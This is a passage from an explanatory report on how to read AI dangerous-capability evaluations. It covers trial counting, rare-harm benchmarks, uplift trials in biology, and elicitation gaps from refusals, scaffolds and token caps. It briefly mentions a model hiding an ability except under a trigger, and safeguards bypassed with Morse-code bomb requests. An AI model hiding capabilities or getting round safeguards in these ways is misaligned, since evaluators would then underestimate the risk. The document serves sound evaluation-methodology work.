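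Testers can save trials by checking results as they arrive. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) describes a test for vaccination campaigns that can stop early once enough people have had a given side effect, and proves that it has the same power as a test of fixed size. In an AI evaluation, such a test would save trials on a model that keeps succeeding but almost none on a model that always fails.

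With the sequential probability ratio test, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, testers can also stop early when a model keeps failing. After each trial, they update the likelihood ratio between two success rates, and they stop when it crosses one of two limits they set beforehand. The method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. If testers want to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and accept a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model and a 20% risk of wrongly failing to clear one, they can stop after 307 failures in a row. Each success along the way adds about 254 to the number of failures they need.

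Testers have to choose the stopping rule before they begin and count every trial. If they discarded the run and started again whenever the model succeeded, even a model at the threshold would eventually fail 299 times in a row, because about one run in 20 would have no successes.

Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. A developer might test for ten capabilities, with a 5% risk of error on each. If its model were exactly at the threshold on all ten and the tests were independent, the developer would have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities. Each of the ten tests would then have a 0.5% risk of error, and showing that a success rate is below 1% would take 528 trials with no successes instead of 299.

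### Repeated attempts at one task

All of these figures assume independent trials, but in many evaluations the trials are not independent. Suppose that a model makes 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks and always fails. If the 500 attempts were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 0.6%. But if the model can either do a task reliably or not do it at all, the 24 attempts after the first at each task add no information. The evaluation then amounts to 20 trials, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is 14%.

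Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. With 25 attempts per task and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 attempts are equivalent to about 147 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 2%.

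Kaur regards this shortcut as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. For the same 500 attempts, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. Both bounds are higher than the naive 0.6%, but they differ enough that a report should state which method the evaluators used. Both methods also require a value for ρ, which evaluators cannot estimate from a run without successes because the results do not vary. They would have to take it from earlier models, partial scores, or a cautious guess.

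More attempts at the same tasks don't reduce error from luck in the choice of tasks. If twenty tasks happen to miss a model's strengths, they will still miss them after 1,000 attempts each. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) raises this source of error for comparisons between models.

Published figures can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. Counted by prompt, the rate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad ones. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response, which matters more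 for deployment.

Trials are even easier to miscount in expert red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, has carried out one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. An independent repetition needs a different expert who starts again with no shared information. If ten experts each make a serious attempt and all fail, the upper bound on the share of such experts who would succeed is 26%, however many prompts they sent. The ten failures are still strong evidence if these experts would very probably have succeeded with a dangerous model, but that strength comes from their skill, not the number of prompts.

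### Harms too rare for a benchmark to detect

In a July 2026 paper, Kaur asks how rare a harm can be before a benchmark of realistic size gives almost no information about it. Her standard example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. For several true rates of harm, the table gives the probability that a model produces no harmful output and the number of independent trials needed to bring that probability below 5%.

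| True rate of harm | No harmful output in 520 trials | No harmful output in 10,000 trials | Trials needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Seeing no successes on 520 prompts would be very surprising if the true success rate were 1 in 100, but more likely than not if it were 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, too few to meet the 5% standard at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

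Kaur then calculates likelihood ratios for two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. She chose half because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If p is 1 in 100, a test of 520 prompts with no successes multiplies the odds of p over half of p by 0.07. If p is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies them by 0.77, which would lower a starting chance of 20% only to 16%.

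Two theorems follow from this calculation. A benchmark of feasible size can provide the strength of evidence an evaluator has specified when the harm rate is above a certain boundary, but not when it is below. At a rate of 1 in 100, 138 clean trials are enough to halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If 100,000 independent trials are the most anyone can run, the boundary for halving the odds is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. She does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the boundary, because those rates are largely unmeasured.

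The exact boundary depends on which hypotheses are compared. Distinguishing a rate of p from half of p takes about twice as many trials as distinguishing p from zero, so a developer that only wanted to distinguish p from zero could test for harms about half as frequent with the same number of trials. This does not change the overall conclusion, since the rates in question span several orders of magnitude.

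Testers can learn more by changing the test than by enlarging it. A stricter grader that also counts partial successes will record more events, which may lift a rare harm above the boundary. A skilled red-teaming campaign can also be far more efficient than a list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, that gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. This comparison is only as reliable as the two percentages, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports how often its procedure succeeds against a positive control.

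Her most unexpected result is that a test with no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output, though readers tend to assume it never is. With 520 prompts, the clean result is stronger only at harm rates above about 1.3 in 1,000, and at 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much evidence.

That last figure is easy to misread. At a rate of 1 in 100, a tester would expect about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts, and at half that rate between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower rate, as a clean result does more strongly. The two results favour opposite hypotheses only when the higher rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. At 2 in 1,000, for example, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.19, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.59. The finding is correct, but a clean result outweighs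 one that favours the higher rate only within a narrow range of rates.

It also applies only to questions about how often a model causes harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually asks whether the model can do something at all. One reproducible success shows that it can, even if other tests find no successes, unless that success is a false alarm. Kaur calculates that if the procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced success makes the odds that the model has the capability 100 times higher.

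A model's harm rate can be low even when its capabilities are dangerous, because the rate also depends on the safeguards, the prompts and the grading. A model that can give instructions for making a nerve agent but refuses 9,999 requests in 10,000 has a low harm rate, which would rise at once if someone removed its safeguards. The formulas still work for capability tests, but only if the trials measure the model's best performance, which the rate of harmful answers from a released product does not measure.

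The calculations also assume that the tested tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. Kaur notes that without this assumption, a clean result places no limit on harm in actual use, because all of the harm might come from a type of request that the test barely covered. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a version of this for tests that examine only a system's answers. It considers simple logic circuits, some of which are correct on every possible input while others are wrong on a few. To reliably distinguish the two kinds, a test needs a number of queries at least comparable to the number of possible inputs divided by the number of errors. With a million possible inputs and 100 errors, that is roughly 10,000 queries, and each yes-or-no variable added to the input doubles the figure if the number of errors stays the same.

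This worst-case result applies to systems whose errors could be anywhere. Real models' abilities are usually related, so failure at easy virology tasks is some evidence about performance on harder ones. The worst case becomes more realistic if a model hides an ability except in response to a particular trigger, or if its safeguards fail for one unusual kind of request, as with the bomb-making instructions in Morse code that the Singapore Consensus describes. A thousand more trials with prompts in plain English would not have made that discovery any more likely.

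## How much a trial with no significant difference shows

When people can sometimes do a task without a model, researchers can measure the model's effect with an uplift trial, which compares a group that has the model with a group that does not. The groups would differ somewhat even if the model had no effect, because one might happen to include more capable people. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the model had no effect. By convention, they call the difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

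A trial can produce a false positive, which is a significant difference when the model has no effect, or a false negative, which is a non-significant difference when it does have one. The conventional significance threshold limits the false positive rate to 5% but sets no limit on the false negative rate, which depends on the number of participants, how much their results vary, and how large the real effect is.

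A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and its 5% significance level is the probability that it finds an effect when there is none. If a trial has 80% power to detect a certain uplift, a non-significant result multiplies the odds of that uplift, compared with no uplift, by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If the trial has only 10% power, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so they barely change.

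### A trial that needed 1,800 patients

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), the classic statement of the problem, objects to doctors calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word suggests that the trial showed there was none. One of its examples is a trial that compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but enrolled 100. If the treatments had differed by enough to matter to doctors, the trial would have had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. A test at the 5% level has the same chance of finding one when there is no difference, so the non-significant result was no evidence either way.

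The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But their 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that the data do not reject at the 5% level) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Several inconclusive trials can give a clear finding when combined. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say the treatment's value went unrecognised for a long time because most of the individual trials found no significant effect.

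AI researchers have drawn the same kind of conclusion from small samples. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the results of an exercise in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups' plans and concluded that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results, because the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants.

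### Reversing the burden of proof

Biosafety researchers had already worked on this problem. In *Negative and positive data, statistical power, and confidence intervals* (2003), the entomologist David Andow set out statistical rules for a journal on the environmental safety of modified organisms. He illustrated them with simulated data from four blocks of land, each with one transgenic and one conventional plot. The data could represent crop yield or insect numbers. The averages for the two types of plot, 19.4 and 25.0, differ by 5.7 before rounding, with a p-value of 0.32.

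The 95% confidence interval for the transgenic crop's effect runs from about −10 to 21. An assessor might therefore report no significant difference, but the data are also compatible with a difference nearly four times as large as the observed one.

In an equivalence test, the assessor chooses the largest tolerable difference and, as in a test against a threshold, assumes that the true difference is larger unless the data contradict this. Andow's data pass the test with a tolerated difference of 25 (p = 0.027) but narrowly fail with 20 (p = 0.058).

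Andow used two-sided p-values. The usual one-sided equivalence test would halve the second figure to 0.029, which would exclude a difference of 20 but still not one of 15. A report therefore has to state whether the assessors used a one-sided or two-sided test. Andow also makes the common mistake of describing these p-values as probabilities that a hypothesis is true. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability of that hypothesis.

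A small, noisy trial helps a developer who hopes to find no significant difference. In an equivalence test, the same trial would fail to clear the product, so the developer needs a more precise one. If Andow's experiment had used 16 blocks, with the same averages and variability, the interval would have run from about 0.6 to 10.8. The assessor would then have found a significant difference and also shown that it was smaller than 11.

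Statistics cannot determine how large a difference to tolerate. Andow leaves that choice to society and requires that it not depend on the data. He suggests tolerating a smaller difference as one way to apply precaution. This fits the Protocol's division of labour, because the decision maker applies caution by stating a limit, without distorting the assessor's estimate. It also fits paragraph 4, as long as nobody treats a failed equivalence test as proof of a large difference. Andow's data fail the test at 20 because there were too few plots, not because the crop had a large effect.

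Each plot supplied ten samples. Samples from the same plot are not independent, just as repeated attempts at one task are not, so the experiment has four replicates of each treatment, not 40. Treating all the samples as independent would give a p-value below 0.001, and the assessor would report strong evidence of a difference that the data do not support.

European regulators adopted equivalence testing for modified plants a few years later. According to *Statistical aspects of environmental risk assessment of GM plants* (Perry, ter Braak and colleagues, 2009), the 2006 guidance of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) stressed statistical power but did not explicitly require applicants to calculate it, and set no minimum sample sizes. EFSA's updated guidance on food and feed, published in 2009, added an equivalence test to the traditional difference test. In the difference test, applicants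 compare the modified plant with its unmodified counterpart. In the equivalence test, they compare it with several commercial varieties that people have long eaten safely and that are grown in the same trials. The natural variation among those varieties sets the tolerated limits.

Perry and colleagues proposed extending the approach to environmental effects. Natural variation among crops is a poor guide to ecological harm, so they recommended "limits of concern" instead. Assessors would set these limits before the field trials, at the smallest effect they consider harmful. The plant passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the limits. The limits need not be symmetrical, since an increase in a harmless insect may matter less than a decline. For AI uplift, only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that a model might make an attacker more capable.

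Using both tests shows whether a trial that found no significant difference also excluded any difference that matters. If it did, the trial is good evidence of safety. If it excluded very little, the question remains unanswered.

### The GPT-4 trial and its correction

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes what was then the largest trial of its kind. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants researched five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release, and graders scored their answers without knowing who had used the model.

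On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant, and that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". But it added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

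OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It tested five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 tests. If it corrected for all of them, a result needed a p-value of 0.001 or lower to count as significant, a fiftieth of the usual 0.05. With 25 people in each arm, this would raise the smallest uplift that a test has an 80% chance of detecting from about 0.7 to about 1.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores).

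When a model is tested against several thresholds, the correction reduces the risk of wrongly clearing it. In its trial, OpenAI tested for a difference instead, so the correction increased that risk by making a real difference easier to miss.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the correction was inappropriate. He wrote that it is meant for researchers who run many tests without a clear hypothesis, but this trial had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate. His argument is the stronger one on this point. OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as a tripwire, and it acknowledged that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives in this kind of work. It also conceded that the trial could detect only very large effects.

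His other evidence is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. Marcus also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at the formulation task, against one of 25 without. A standard 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 31 percentage points. The comparison does not establish any uplift, but it does not rule out that GPT-4 would have helped another 30 in every 100 experts succeed.

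Newer guidance would not entirely prevent a repeat of this dispute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It recommends emphasising effect sizes with confidence intervals over whether a result is significant, and treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. It also sets a stricter significance threshold, 0.005, for novel causal claims. That threshold is reasonable for a claim that AI helps students learn, but a developer that applied it to a test for dangerous uplift would miss such uplift more often, because a trial with 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only about 50% power at 0.005. In an equivalence test, the stricter threshold would reduce the risk of wrongly clearing a model.

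### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work published so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

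The preregistered main outcome was completing three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

At that confidence level, the trial rules out the possibility that the models multiplied novices' chances by more than 2.62. It does not rule out that the models doubled those chances or cut them by three quarters.

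The result looks more reassuring in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference between about −10 and 7 points. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed, a gain of about 22 points and a ratio of 2.1. The data exclude the gain but not the ratio. The same is true of the outside forecasts that Hong and colleagues quote, 12% and 27%, which imply a gain of about 15 points and a ratio of about 2.3. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

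Andow warned that choosing a scale also means choosing how to describe the risk. The difference in percentage points shows how many more people like these participants would succeed. The ratio may be more useful for applying the result to people with a much higher or lower chance of success, but the trial provides much less information about the ratio.

Few people completed the tasks in either group, so the trial had little power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 20% chance that the models tripled the odds and an 80% chance that they did nothing. Learning only that the result was not significant should lower the 20% to about 7%. If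 the reader had instead assigned the 20% to a doubling, it should fall only to about 14%.

Andow would not have accepted such calculations in his journal, because a confidence interval already shows which effects the data have not ruled out. But they help explain why this interval is so wide, and they help researchers plan the next trial. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without the models and the models had no effect, researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of excluding a gain of 6.6 percentage points with a one-sided 5% test. To exclude a gain half that size, they would need about 700 in each group.

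Some of the trial's results also suggest that the models helped. People who had them did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without them (p = 0.059). They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that the models made success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. Its upper limit matches the one for the main outcome, but the two come from different analyses of different quantities.

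For the three-task sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the Bayesian model estimated 1.32 because it also used data from tasks on which more people succeeded. That is sensible if AI helps to a similar degree with all of these tasks, but misleading if it helps with growing cells and not with assembling DNA.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, wrote in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means more than about two and a half times, but the trial cannot give that confidence to a policymaker who considers a doubling large.

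### Results that expire

None of these intervals apply to current models. Participants in the laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running (METR 2026, a post by one of the trial's senior authors). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use in between.

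*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives direct evidence that the older result may understate what novices could now do. It examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people in the model group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, and 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four chose the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The wrong choices came at a stage that needs no manual skill, where mid-2025 models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

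*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A reader who had seen only the laboratory trial might have concluded that models were of little use to novices in biology.

Two newer trials also tested planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the larger of the two, tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. The researchers counted an uplift as material if, on at least one measure, the gains for both new and revised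 plans were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and came to at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The 10% limit improves on the GPT-4 trial, in which OpenAI had not settled how large an uplift would matter. But the rule still puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects an uplift. If the average gain in biology were 12% of the scale, with a confidence interval from −2% to 26%, the result would count under the rule as no material uplift, even though the best estimate was above the limit. An equivalence test would rule out a material uplift only if the upper end of the interval fell below 10%, and the paper's main text gives no intervals. Requiring significance in two comparisons makes a real uplift even easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real uplift and their errors were independent, both would detect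 it only 64% of the time.

Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. This would be convincing evidence that the safeguards worked if the second trial was large enough to detect the original uplift. A much smaller trial could have produced the same result even if the safeguards had no effect.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the other trial, which compared how well an early version of the company's model Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection describes the study as small and "not statistically significant", but from that alone a reader cannot tell how much more help Beam might give than Kimi K3.

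What a negative result shows also depends on the comparison. Perry and colleagues cite an analysis of 42 field experiments in which insects and other invertebrates were generally more abundant among insect-resistant crops than in conventional fields sprayed with insecticide. Some kinds, however, were less abundant than in unsprayed fields. Similarly, if Kimi K3 already helps novices a great deal, Beam could help them just as much, and even a very large trial comparing the two would find no difference.

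## Whether the test drew out what the model can do

The statistics in the last two sections describe a model as the testers ran it. Someone with better tools or more patience may get better performance from the same model, and researchers call the difference the elicitation gap. A wider gap makes a capable model more likely to fail the test, which lowers the detection probability.

The simplest gap between a model's score and its ability comes from refusals. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to use a web browser scored above the company's human expert baseline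 of about 20%. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the zero that the model lacked the knowledge.

### Prompts, tools and graders

Further training, as in OpenAI's study, changes the model, but AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to raise a model's performance without changing it. Testers can prompt the model to plan or to split up the task, and can give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They can generate several answers and choose the best. They can also put the model in a scaffold, software that runs it in a loop and feeds back the results of its actions, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance by as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have.

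A 2024 dispute over a cybersecurity benchmark shows how much these choices can matter. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 included tests of whether models could exploit bugs in small programs, and Meta concluded that none did very well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Meta had given the model a whole source file and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Project Zero's system, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run short programs and use a debugger, and it checked each answer automatically.

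On one set of tests, which involved making a program write past the end of a block of memory, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every task in at least one attempt. The table separates the effect of Naptime from that of extra attempts.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
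| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

For the two stronger models, Naptime mattered far more than the number of attempts. The two weaker models gained much less, partly because a model has to be fairly capable to use several tools in sequence. The wording of the task also lowered their scores. Neither prompt told the model that it had to exploit a bug, and when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly.

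The grading method also changed the results. In a second set of tests, the model had to make a program crash. When Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, with the same prompt and a single attempt. They also found that some of these tests had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Removing it lowered Naptime's best score from 0.76 to 0.58, so part of the apparent gain in skill had come from a flaw in the test.

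Scaffolds still make a difference to much newer models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-style tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, but changed GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. In an earlier comparison that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar gap on software tasks, solving 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

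The scaffold with the lowest score also had different tools, so the loop itself may not explain the whole 28-point gap. The figure also leaves out attempts that a software fault spoiled. In Starace's results, the gap shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers, because the fault mostly hit the better scaffolds. A tester who scores crashes as failures can therefore hide an elicitation gap as well as understate the model's ability.

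### How long the model may work

Testers usually cap how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. The cap limits how long the model can work and how many mistakes it can correct. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as the usual cap allows. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

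*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones in five other areas. The table shows average gains across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
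| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The three small gains do not all mean the same thing. On HealthBench, the models had more than 600 times the usual budget and hardly improved, which is good evidence that a shortage of tokens was not holding them back. On the two software benchmarks, the usual budget was already more than half the largest one, so there was little room for a gain to appear. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from a lower starting point, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

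McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models learned after each attempt whether they were right, but only 9 when they did not. The 25-point gain is the better guide to hacking, where an attacker can check each attempt, and the 9-point gain is the better guide to laboratory work. Even the 9-point gain may overstate the benefit to a user, who would still have to pick the right answer from those submitted.

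Token limits especially affect cyber tests. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues report on were still solving more of AISI's short hacking tasks when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that with 2.5 million tokens the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 2 hours, and that with 50 million they succeed as often on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau in performance as models were given more compute.

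AISI still caps one of its regular measurements at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models would succeed so often that it could not calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. A low cap is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but the result does not show the most a model can do.

If scores are still rising at the cap, the last score is a lower bound. The Annex III rule fits this case well, because nobody knows how the curve continues. A developer should not treat the last score as the model's limit, and a critic should not assume that the curve would have reached the capability threshold. Testers can often take a measurement instead of making either assumption. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.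 AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the threshold were 20%, the model would pass it at roughly 14 million tokens, even though a test that stopped at 2 million would have put it well below the threshold.

Cost is a weak reason to stop this kind of test early. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. But a budget that was large enough for older models may be too small for newer ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at lower budgets than most later models did.

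### Effort that added little

A more elaborate scaffold does not always raise a model's score. Readers sometimes suspected that METR's simple scaffolds understated what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by comparing how long a task models could complete with each scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, hardly changed the result.

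METR's plausible explanation is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, while its tests run without anyone present. METR also read the transcripts of the attempts in which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some, the model had answered correctly, but the scoring software had rejected the answer because it contained a space or a line break. METR corrected those scores. Otherwise, it would have underestimated the products and might have drawn a stronger conclusion than the data supported.

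OpenAI's study of gpt-oss went further by retraining the model itself. Anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded, so Wallace and colleagues tried to act as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

In biology, scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used its browser better. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In hacking, where the original model had never refused and browsing rarely helped, extra training produced only a slight gain that could have been chance. Three further methods, including letting the model choose the best of several next steps, each added no more than four percentage points. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without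 hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either area.

This is much stronger evidence than a low score from the release version would have been, because testers with OpenAI's own training methods had tried to raise the score. It still applies only to the methods they tried. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum: their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Most of the hacking failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon, and a better scaffold might have fixed some of these. The team estimated that the model would need 367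 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker looking for flaws in public code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

### People who use the model, and the model itself

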